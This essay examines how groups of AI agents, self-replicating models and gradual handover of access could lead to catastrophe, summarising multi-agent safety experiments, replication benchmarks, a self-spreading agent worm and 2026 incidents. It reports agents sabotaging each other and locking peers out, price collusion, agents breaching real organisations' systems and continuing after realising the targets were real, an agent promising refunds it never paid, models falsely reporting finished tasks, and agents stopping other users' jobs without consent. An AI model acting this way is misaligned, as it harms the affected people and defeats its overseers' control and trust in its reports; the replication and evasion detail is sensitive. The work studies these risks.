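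A patchwork AGI would still be a general intelligence, so it would be consistent with the claim that a catastrophe requires one. But testers could miss that general intelligence if they examined systems one at a time. To refute the claim, a group of systems would have to be able to cause a catastrophe without being generally intelligent.

### Two safe agents that make an unsafe pair

Suppose a firm forbids payments to suppliers that nobody has vetted. Agent A can add names to the list of approved suppliers but can't pay anyone. Agent B can pay anyone on the list but can't change it. Let *a* be the power to add a supplier, *b* the power to pay one, and *f* the forbidden payment. The only rule is that *a* and *b* together make *f* possible. A safety test works out everything that an agent can reach from what it holds:

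- Agent A holds *a*. The rule also requires *b*, so A can't reach *f* and passes.
- Agent B holds *b*. The rule also requires *a*, so B can't reach *f* and passes.
- The pair holds both *a* and *b*. The rule applies, so the pair can reach *f* and fails.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, uses an example of this form to prove that two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union. A set S is safe if its *closure*, cl(S), contains nothing forbidden. The closure is everything that a holder of S can reach by applying the rules until they yield nothing new. Spera counts tools and services as capabilities, so the theorem covers access as well as skill.

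This kind of failure requires a rule with at least two conditions. If every rule had only one, the pair could reach each new capability through a chain of rules starting from a single capability. The agent that held that starting capability could have followed the chain alone, so testing each agent separately would have revealed the danger.

Spera's smallest unsafe combinations are minimal sufficient sets, meaning that if any one capability is missing, the rest are safe. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when their combined capabilities include at least one such set. A group can therefore be unsafe even if it isn't general and its members lack broad resources. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, and that computer-security researchers have studied for decades how someone can combine permissions to gain more access than anyone intended.

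If engineers know all the rules, they can check a particular group quickly by applying the rules until nothing new appears. This takes time roughly proportional to the size of the system. Spera also proves that detecting whether a group gains any ability through a joint rule is *P-complete*, which means that computers can solve the problem in a reasonable time but probably can't speed it up much by working on many parts at once.

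Spera also wrongly classes the problem of deciding whether a given set is a *minimal* unsafe one as *coNP-complete*, which would mean that nobody knows how to solve it quickly. A quick method is to check that the whole set is unsafe and that removing any one member makes it safe. For a set of 20 capabilities, this takes 21 checks. Listing *all* the minimal unsafe sets can be impractical, because there may be so many of them. If a forbidden result has 20 requirements, and each has its own two tools that can meet it, the 40 tools produce 2²⁰ minimal unsafe sets, which is more than a million.

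In practice, a bigger difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of the rules. Spera analysed 900 records of AI systems using several tools and found joint requirements in 42.6% of them. Such requirements are common in ordinary work, but these tasks were not dangerous, so the figure doesn't measure how often a combination would cause harm.

The number of possible combinations also grows much faster than the number of agents. Suppose that any two agents that deal with each other have a 1 in 100,000 chance of forming a dangerous pair. Ten agents that all deal with one another form 45 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair is dangerous is about 0.05%. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, and the chance is more than 99%. But if each of the thousand dealt with only five others, there would be 2,500 pairs and a chance of about 2.5%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes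 that the pairs are independent, but the example shows how much the risk can depend on the number of connections, which is why the cost of connecting agents matters.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have already shown that people can misuse models that are each safe on their own by combining them. Spera's model assumes that adding an agent never reduces what a group can do, but real agents interfere with each other, and several experiments from 2026 measured the effect.

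### Teams that miss what one agent would catch

Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether a cooperative team is as careful as a single agent running on the same model. Each team had a manager, which divided up the work, and eight coders. One task was to write a program that decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the 100 test patients. 28 of them had sepsis, so it had to catch at least 27 cases. Treating 27 people at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much to prioritize safety over cost.

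With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents, so teams missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term psychologists use when bystanders fail to help because other people are present. The coders tended to stay within their own parts of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had found it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so the behaviours accounted for 84%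 of it. This is good evidence but not proof, because the AI model that labelled the behaviours knew how each run had turned out. That might have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

A second task gave a different ranking. The agents had to build a program that recommended 50 of 90 news articles, attracting as many readers as possible while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the gaps less well than in the first task. A developer therefore can't predict how safe a team will be from a test of one agent, or even from a test of the same team on another task.

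Having agents review each other's work did not consistently close the gap, even when some were told to look for safety problems, and neither did having them coordinate in a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document about the safety of the whole system and make one coder responsible for it, with the power to change any file. Even this closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task. In a separate test, teams wrote consulting proposals for clients whose requests ranged from managing factory waste to evading sanctions. Teams running on Opus 4.1 behaved less ethically than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead made them behave more ethically than the single agent.

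All the models in these experiments came from Anthropic, and every agent in a team ran on the same model. The experiments therefore show what happens when developers divide tasks and responsibility among agents, but not what happens when they combine specialized systems with different skills.

### Agents that serve different people

Srinivasan's agents at least had a common assignment. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen studied agents that each serve a different user. They compared a *coordinator*, one agent acting for everybody, with a team in which each user had an agent and the agents could exchange messages. They built 77 scenarios in which users competed for something: a computing budget, time to test software before a release, appointments at a full clinic, or a say in a group order or booking. The table shows how two Claude models did in the first three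 settings:

| Setting and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

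In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed in different ways. When agents shared a computing budget, fewer of them acted as the group grew. Among Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Some OpenAI and Qwen models instead often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, although the runs in which this happened usually scored higher. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order was almost always sent the special request, but the request arrived in time in only 47–67% of cases. More communication didn't always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and about 70% with them.

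Many of these failures were easy to reduce. Clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate at the clinic from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's rate. When the booking software required agents to read their messages before ordering, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of the cases that had previously failed, compared with 46% when the researchers reran those cases without the change.

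Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more serious conflict. Researchers told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. They ran this experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours each time. With every model, the agents soon acted as if the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, sometimes with malicious software that copied itself, and some locked the others out of the computer. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though some of those agents had used force first.

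Each agent in this experiment had an ordinary, harmless task and more access than it needed. The conflict came from the combination of tasks, so a safety test of any one agent alone would not have revealed it.

### Why a group may be less than the sum of its parts

The same experiments also give reason to doubt that a group of agents could do anything as difficult as a takeover, because agents that can't share a clinic's calendar would struggle to sustain a conspiracy. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* raises the same problem for Karnofsky's many copies of one human-level system.

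Groups of agents also typically use 3 to 10 times as much text as a single agent to do an equivalent task, according to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, because they have to repeat background information and pass messages. This extra work doesn't always produce a better result. Paliskara and colleagues cite one study in which a single agent often matched a group of similar agents, and another, covering 260 set-ups, in which coordination reduced accuracy on tasks that had to be done in sequence.

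Errors can also build up as work passes from agent to agent, as they do over the steps of a long plan. Checking would help, but the sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to check the finished product. One unhelpful member can delay a whole group. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), an agent that replied promptly but kept making excuses often delayed a meeting past the week it was supposed to happen.

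Groups can also fail to use what their members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates, and divided the decisive facts among them. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using other models only 17–36%. This would seriously weaken a plan that depends on combining secrets from many places.

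Other results are more favourable to groups. In another of its experiments, 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum searched software for security flaws and found 266, compared with 21 for agents working separately. Much of the difference came from the group doing more work and searching more widely. In the code that both searched, the two methods found about as many flaws per unit of computing. But only 12 of the flaws were found by both methods, and the agents in the group built their own tools and learned to specialise. Paliskara and colleagues also point out that many agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

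These weaknesses may not last. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that most groups of agents have so far relied on elaborate prompts, and that developers will increasingly train agents to cooperate. Mythos 5's results in the conflict and the group decisions suggest that coordination can improve quickly, though Anthropic found that it does not automatically improve with a model's other abilities. The strength of the objection against current groups therefore gives little assurance about later ones.

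### Harm without a common goal

Poor coordination is a much weaker protection against accidents. The trading programs in the 2010 flash crash had no common aim, and drove prices down by reacting to one another. The sepsis experiment also shows how agents could cause deaths while all of them were trying to do their jobs. According to the task's instructions, every missed case is fatal. If a hospital relied completely on the Mythos Preview teams' programs for 400 similar patients, about 66 more people would die than with a single agent's program. That is more than the 50 casualties in California's definition of catastrophic risk, although the law doesn't cover this kind of failure. Doctors would also examine the patients, and would probably notice the missed cases long before there were 66 extra deaths.

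Much larger accidents would require many systems to fail together, which is more likely if they all run on the same model. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their copy of a project. In another, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs, and each tried to get ahead by sending requests repeatedly. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found, in five models, that groups of nine agents left capacity unused because they reacted alike to the same evidence. Giving each agent a different random number reduced the waste.

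A jammed job queue is a nuisance, but the same behaviour in systems that control electricity or hospital supplies could do physical damage in many places at once. Such failures seem much less likely to cause human extinction. Agents with no common goal would not work together to stop people from repairing the damage, so extinction would require failures that became irreversible and nearly universal before anyone could respond. People could also lose influence without the agents having a joint plan, but this would happen slowly rather than as a sudden accident.

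Dividing abilities and access among many agents should make a deliberate takeover harder, because the agents would have to agree on a plan and keep it secret. Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people can easily disrupt such collusion by using systems with different knowledge and roles, rewarding some for exposing faults in others' proposals, and preventing the systems from remembering earlier dealings.

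Today's agents often don't meet these conditions, because many are copies of one model and have ways to communicate. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete to sell the same product. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

Groups of AI agents have also taken part in real cyberattacks, as Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation. He argues that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than individual agents, because an agent can often achieve a modest goal alone but has a reason to recruit others for a difficult one. This is speculative, and Anderson acknowledges that the agents that hacked Hugging Face kept to the modest goal of finding the answers to their test. He also warns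 that a shared environment could make many agents misbehave at once, even if none had a lasting goal of its own, so a takeover attempt might begin without a long conspiracy.

Even peaceful cooperation among agents can weaken human control. In several of the programming conflicts, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest between their versions of the program, and the losing agents gave up the tasks their users had set. This was much better than sabotage, but the agents decided among themselves whose instructions to follow.

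So fragmentation probably makes takeover harder and accidents more likely, but only if the agents differ. A thousand copies of one model offer less protection against collusion than a thousand different systems, and they are more likely to fail together. The most effective remedies for accidents also undo some of the fragmentation. Srinivasan and colleagues made teams safer by letting one agent change any file. Paliskara and colleagues improved the use of a shared computing budget by adding a lead agent, and in some versions only that agent had the tools to change jobs. If such an agent had a harmful goal, it would not need to persuade the others to share that access.

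## How an AI system could gain resources and abilities step by step

An AI system might also get access that nobody gave it, and use each gain to get more. Suppose the AI bookkeeper can send email and spend $50 a month on software. It could offer its services to other small firms, spend the income on computing power, and run a second copy of itself to find more customers. By repeating this, it might eventually control a lot of money and many computers.

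The bookkeeper's case is an objection to the claim that a catastrophe requires broad resources. The bookkeeper did have broad resources by the time it could do much damage, so the claim can still be defended. But the claim then doesn't help anyone decide which systems are safe to deploy, because an inspection on the first day would have found almost nothing to worry about. For the same reason, Apollo's state of vulnerability counts access that a system could acquire.

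The objection holds only if a system can turn a little access into a lot. It would have to complete each step using what it had gained so far, before anyone stopped it.

### Earning, persuading, hiring and taking

A system could earn money by selling work such as software or translations. It could persuade people to give it money, passwords or permissions, honestly or by fraud. It could hire people to do things it can't do, like signing a lease. Or it could break into computers and use them without paying. Each method has a weak point. A system that earns money needs somewhere to keep it, and banks have to check who their customers are. People who have been deceived may complain, and people who have been hired may talk. A break-in gives the computers' owner a reason to investigate.

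Each of these methods could help with the others. An AI system with money can buy computing power and run more copies of itself, which can then do more paid work or try more ways of breaking into other systems. If it steals computing power, it can run copies without earning money first. The copies share the original's weaknesses, but the system can use its income to buy tools and hire people with the skills it lacks.

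An AI system can keep growing only if each round of growth produces more than it uses. If a copy costs $30 a day to run and earns $20, making more copies loses money faster. If it earns $33, the surplus from ten copies pays for an eleventh. A small increase in earnings can therefore determine whether the system runs out of money or keeps growing.

### Why many goals make resources useful

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things. Even a chess-playing robot could win more games with more computing power, and it couldn't win any if somebody switched it off. Bostrom later called this idea *instrumental convergence*. "Instrumental" means that the robot would seek resources only as a means to winning.

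The argument applies best to goals that take a long time to achieve, because an agent pursuing one does better the longer it survives and the more resources it controls. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that AI companies are training models to pursue such goals with less supervision.

The main reason to doubt that an AI system would seek resources is that they can be useful for a goal without being worth pursuing. Almost anyone could do more with an extra million dollars, but few people rob banks, because they would probably fail and lose what they already have. A system that can quickly finish its job with the tools it has gains nothing by acquiring a data centre. Using decision theory, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that agents with randomly chosen desires would lean towards actions that keep more choices open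 later, but would have no general bias towards gathering resources. Whether a system would seek resources therefore depends on its particular goals and on what it could get away with.

None of this matters much in cases of misuse, where a person can tell the system to gather resources and the question is whether it is able to do so.

### Tests of autonomous replication

Most experiments on this question have looked at *autonomous replication*, in which an AI system copies itself to new computers and keeps the copies running without human help. To copy a language model, a system needs the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers the model learned in training. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret. The makers of *open-weight* models publish them, so a system can copy one of those models without stealing the weights and needs only a computer to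 run the copy on.

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *RepliBench*, a set of tests that divides replication into parts. Black, Stickland and colleagues worked backwards from an imagined system that had spread across the internet and identified four abilities it would have needed: getting money or computing power, obtaining the weights, running them on new computers, and staying on those computers for a long time. The tests contain 86 tasks in 20 families.

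Of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. In 15 of the 20 task families, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. When only the hardest versions of the tasks were counted, that fell to 9 families. Allowing ten attempts is lenient, since a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has a 52% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.93¹⁰). Such a low success rate may be enough if a system can retry unnoticed, but not if its first failure raises an alarm.

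According to UK AISI's *RepliBench* announcement, the models tested could rent computers from cloud companies, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy model weights past simple security. They also persuaded some simulated people to give them money. They struggled to get weights past more realistic defences or to set up copies that would keep running reliably, and they could not pass the identity checks that banks use.

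The banks and cloud companies in these tests were mostly simulated, whereas real companies investigate accounts that look odd. Each task was also tested separately, so a model that passed them all might still fail a real attempt, which requires completing every stage in order. UK AISI therefore treats the tests mainly as a way to show that a model can't replicate, since a model that fails a necessary task probably can't do the whole. The scores could also be too low, because some models refused to continue after identifying the simulation, and others reported that they had finished when they had done nothing.

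Black and colleagues add that human help could fill the gaps. One person with a passport and a bank account would solve the identity problem, so a system might need a single accomplice instead of a new ability.

A year later Air and colleagues, who work at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, put the stages together. An agent had to break into a second computer, copy a complete model onto it, and start the copy. The attempt succeeded if the copy answered requests. The table shows results for five of the models, leaving out runs in which the model refused to take part:

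| Model | Broke into the computer | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 58% | 33% |

Opus 4 broke in every time but hardly ever completed the replication, because it lacked the more tedious skill of moving a very large file and getting complicated software to run at the destination. Opus 4.6 could do that most of the time nine months later, which shows that a missing skill can be a barrier to replication and still disappear within a year.

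In the runs behind the 81% figure, the Claude models copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, because they had no access to their own. To copy itself on its own initiative, Claude would also have to steal its weights from Anthropic. The Qwen models did copy themselves, although Qwen3.5-122B refused to take part in 77 of its 124 runs. Refusals are weak protection in an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

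Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a computer in Canada. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help, it spread to computers in the United States, Finland and India, where the researchers ended the experiment. This run was a demonstration rather than a typical result. In separate tests, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19% of the time at making the first copy, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. With only one attempt at each stage, it would complete all three about once in a thousand tries.

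The researchers made these break-ins easy. Each target had a single simple flaw and no defences, and the agent started out with the target's location. Outside the experiment, an agent would have to search for targets, and most computers on the internet don't have the powerful chips these models need. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle.

Cybersecurity experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expect that copying a model across a monitored network would also look suspicious, because it moves so much data. The weights and software for Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes. One of the experts thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos cannot feasibly replicate for now, because it needs so much hardware. But someone will only notice the copying if they are watching, and Air and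 colleagues note that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas organisations typically take 10 days to detect an intruder.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) used a more varied network, which included Windows computers and household devices with flaws that are common in real companies. They built a *worm*, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Older worms relied on a fixed set of weaknesses, so people could stop them by repairing those. This one worked out a separate plan for each machine it reached. It ran its language model on the computers it had captured, so no AI company could have stopped it by closing an account.

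### Replication on household devices

If a model needed only cheap hardware, it could run in far more places. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested this possibility for Anthropic. In one experiment, a small model got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. In another, the researchers spread a larger model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. It generated only 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. Epoch AI estimates that a person thinks the equivalent of 240,000 tokens in a working day, which the 15 boxes would take about a week to generate.

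The third experiment tested the whole process on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete it and reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. They did better when they could leave notes for later copies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, without any new training.

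The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes two large simplifications in the experiment. The imitation devices didn't require a login, and the model in charge of the copying ran on a separate server because it was too big to run on them. Zhou and Freeman accept that the missing login makes their result an upper bound on real-world success. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software had started the programs and told them to spread. He concluded that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still didn't demonstrate self-replication on such devices.

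Kurtzer is right about what the experiment demonstrated. The models small enough to run on a TV box couldn't do the whole job, and the model that could was too large for the box. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Even then, a small model would have to deal with passwords and internet providers. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (2026) that providers could notice large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate, and could cut off infected customers.

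On the other hand, real devices of this kind are often badly protected. An ordinary malicious program called Kimwolf infected more than two million of them, mostly cheap TV boxes. According to Stanciuc, a network that large would have only about as much computing power as 40 H100 chips. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. Under Karnofsky's assumption about how much computing power a human-level worker needs, 40 chips could run about a hundred such workers. At the cloud prices Air and colleagues give, anyone could rent the same amount of computing power for $2,400 to $3,800 a day. Household devices would therefore be a poor source of computing power. They would mostly help a system survive, because nobody could shut down two million of them at once.

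### Businesses run by AI

A system that rents its computers has to earn enough to pay for them. Air and colleagues put the cost of the chip that runs Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, so each copy would need to earn $24 to $48 a day.

AI systems did badly in early attempts to run a business. In June 2025 Anthropic published the results of Project Vend, in which Claude managed a small automated shop in the company's office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from the testing company Andon Labs filled the shelves. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that it could have bought for $15. The value of the business fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

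With newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money later that year. But when Anthropic and Andon Labs put a similar shop in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, journalists persuaded the AI running it to give away nearly everything, including a games console, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt. An AI system will have trouble accumulating money if strangers can persuade it to give money away.

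Andon Labs also runs a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and operates a vending machine for a year. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, finished with about $8,000 on average, partly by promising refunds that it didn't pay. Its profit was about $20 a day, slightly less than the rent for a chip that runs a much smaller model. But a vending machine limits how much anyone can earn, and companies pay far more for software. Models that can finish software projects could probably cover their costs if they found customers.

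In all these cases, people supplied the premises, the bank account and a legal owner. For an unsupervised system, the hardest part of earning money may be receiving and keeping it, which is where the models in RepliBench failed. It could find a person to hold the account, but that person could take the money.

### Systems that agents reached without permission in 2026

In the replication studies, researchers told agents to break into systems. But in 2026, several agents, including those that hacked Hugging Face, entered real systems while doing something else or went outside an exercise that was supposed to be sealed off.

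Another case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the events using documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get unpublished data from a government health institute, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

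The delay in discovering the breach is more worrying than the agent's goal or the damage, which were both modest. OpenAI recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of old test and training runs. It emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and the agency didn't notice the email for another day and a half.

After the Hugging Face case, Anthropic reviewed its own records. It disclosed three cases in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three began as hacking exercises. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a mistake in the set-up had given it one.

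- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It obtained passwords and several hundred rows of data from the company's database, and carried on after recognising that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
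- An unreleased research model examined about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, and changed its explanation of the others. It had first said that the models reasonably mistook the real internet for part of a simulation. It then reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the targets were real. The model usually continued anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to reasoning that favoured whatever conclusion let the model continue.

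Mythos 5 also illustrated Omohundro's argument on a small scale. It needed an account to publish its software, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. It then tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number. Each of these goals arose because it would help achieve the one before it, and none was part of the exercise.

But the model stopped looking for money as soon as it found a free email service. It didn't save anything for later or try to copy itself, and Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that a model was pursuing goals beyond its task. This supports the doubt about instrumental convergence as much as it supports the argument, because an agent with a limited task looked for only what the task required. The danger would be greater with a task that had no natural end, such as making as much money as possible.

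The incidents also happened under unusual conditions. The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds before release, and most users don't ask for a cyberattack. The July review found six such runs among 141,006 in which Claude might have had internet access, or about 1 in 23,500. At the same rate, a million similar runs would produce about 43.

### How fast copies could multiply

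Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies of a system that spread through household devices to double every few days. If a single copy began doubling every three days and nobody removed any copies, 20 doublings would produce about a million copies in 60 days.

Suppose defenders do remove some. Doubling every three days is the same as growing at a continuous rate of about 0.23 a day (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 3). If they remove copies at a rate *d*, the expected number after *t* days is

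N(t) = e^((0.23 − d) × t)

The population grows if *d* is below 0.23 and shrinks if it is above. Small changes near that point have a very large effect:

| Removal rate per day | Average number of copies after 60 days |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,050,000 |
| 0.10 | 2,600 |
| 0.20 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 |

At a removal rate of 0.25 a day, a copy survives for four days on average and makes about 0.92 new copies in that time, slightly too few to replace itself. Defenders therefore need to remove copies faster than the copies reproduce, but they don't need a central off switch or a way to find every copy at once. Epidemics end in the same way when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average.

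Removing copies at a rate just above the threshold would clear them slowly. If defenders did nothing until there were a million copies and then removed them at a rate of 0.25 a day, it would take about two years to get down to one. At 0.5 a day, it would take 52 days. Starting early helps even more, because after 10 days there would be only about 10 copies. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, which is longer than this hypothetical system would take to fill a network as large as Kimwolf's.

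Defenders can also reduce the growth rate. If owners secured half of the vulnerable devices, a copy that chose its targets at random would spread to a new device half as often. Growth would fall to about 0.12 a day, and a removal rate slightly above that would be enough to make the number of copies shrink. Securing devices and removing copies could therefore work in combination even if each would fail alone.

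The faster an AI system copies itself, the faster defenders must remove the copies. If the number of copies doubles every three days, internet providers and device owners have some time to act. Each copy in Air's experiment took less than an hour to make. If the number doubled every hour, defenders would have to remove the average copy within about an hour and a half to stop the growth, which only automatic systems could do. The copies would soon run out of suitable machines, but they might already have done the damage by then.

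Real populations would not follow the formula exactly. Growth slows as the easy targets run out, and defenders tend to find the careless copies first, so the removal rate may fall over time. A worm like the one built by Guan and colleagues could also change its approach when people fixed a weakness. However, copies of the same model behave similarly, so a sign that reveals one may reveal the rest.

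### Gaining new abilities

More copies and more money alone don't make a system better at the tasks it fails. To improve, it could write notes for its successors, as the small models did in Anthropic's experiment, buy better tools, or replace itself with a better model. Some agents in the Palisade study downloaded a model from a public website instead of copying the one they had. A system that did this regularly could gain abilities whenever a company published a stronger open-weight model, without doing any research of its own, though the new model might not pursue the old one's goals.

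Bostrom's scenario depends on a system that improves AI. Companies are trying to automate AI research, and the 46% success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests that they have partly succeeded. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's software, and that the company's engineers produce about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that on a test of reproducing the results of published computer research, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered it 15 months later.

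The slowest parts of research hold back the rest, so these numbers don't mean that research goes eight times as fast. If agents did 46% of the work instantly and people did the other 54% at their usual speed, the whole project would go only 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). People still have to do most of the work that agents usually fail at, such as writing the code that serves models to users. They also have to check the agents' results, which takes longer as agents produce more. To escape this limit, a self-improving system would have to become good at nearly every part of the work, including those where progress has been slow.

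A shortage of computing power may also stall the loop, because testing ideas and training new models both require it. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic expects that if models could fully improve themselves, their rate of progress would depend almost entirely on the available computing power. Better algorithms can reduce the computing power needed, but each further improvement may be harder to find.

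This limit would be severe for an escaped system. A network of two million household devices, such as TV boxes, with the computing power of 40 H100s would need about 1,650 years to do the computation used to train Grok 4, even if the devices could work together perfectly. Renting 40 H100s would cost roughly $2,400 a day, which is also the list price of the AI that OpenAI's median researcher uses daily. The network would therefore give the system about as much AI assistance as that one researcher has.

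An AI system working inside a company that develops AI could gain new abilities through its assigned work, without stealing computers or fooling a bank, as long as the company kept approving its experiments. Its job is to make AI more capable, people want it to succeed, and the company has some of the largest collections of chips in the world.

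## How people hand over access a little at a time

Owners who trust an AI system may give it the access it needs one permission at a time, because each permission saves them money. The system then doesn't have to escape, steal or fool a bank to get that access. If many companies and governments do this, AI systems could end up with broad access to money, networks and machinery without anyone having decided that they should. An inspection at the start would give no warning of this, as is also true of a system that gathers resources by its own efforts.

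### From advice to payments to purchasing

Suppose the firm's AI bookkeeper at first only recommends whether to pay each invoice, and a clerk decides. After a year in which the clerk almost always agrees, the owner lets the system pay known suppliers up to $5,000 without approval, and later removes the limit. By then the system has better information about prices and late deliveries than anyone in the firm, so the owner also lets it choose suppliers, negotiate with them and place orders. Each decision is sensible given the one before, but nobody ever asks whether an AI system should control most of the firm's spending.

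The owner keeps going because the checks cost more than they save. In an invented example, the firm makes 50,000 payments a year, and checking each one takes $2 of the clerk's time, or $100,000 in total. The system gets one payment in 2,000 wrong, at an average cost of $1,000. Even if the clerk caught all 25 mistakes, the checks would save only $25,000, so the firm gains at least $75,000 a year by dropping them. A rival that drops its own checks can cut its prices, which leaves a firm that keeps checking worse off even though its costs haven't changed. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect this pressure to spread from routine work to investment and supply management, until companies that insist on strict human oversight can no longer compete.

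Human skills then decline. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this can start before AI can do the job, because neither firms nor students want to pay for training in work they expect machines to take over. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". It makes the expected change more likely, since fewer skilled people are left to compete with the machines.

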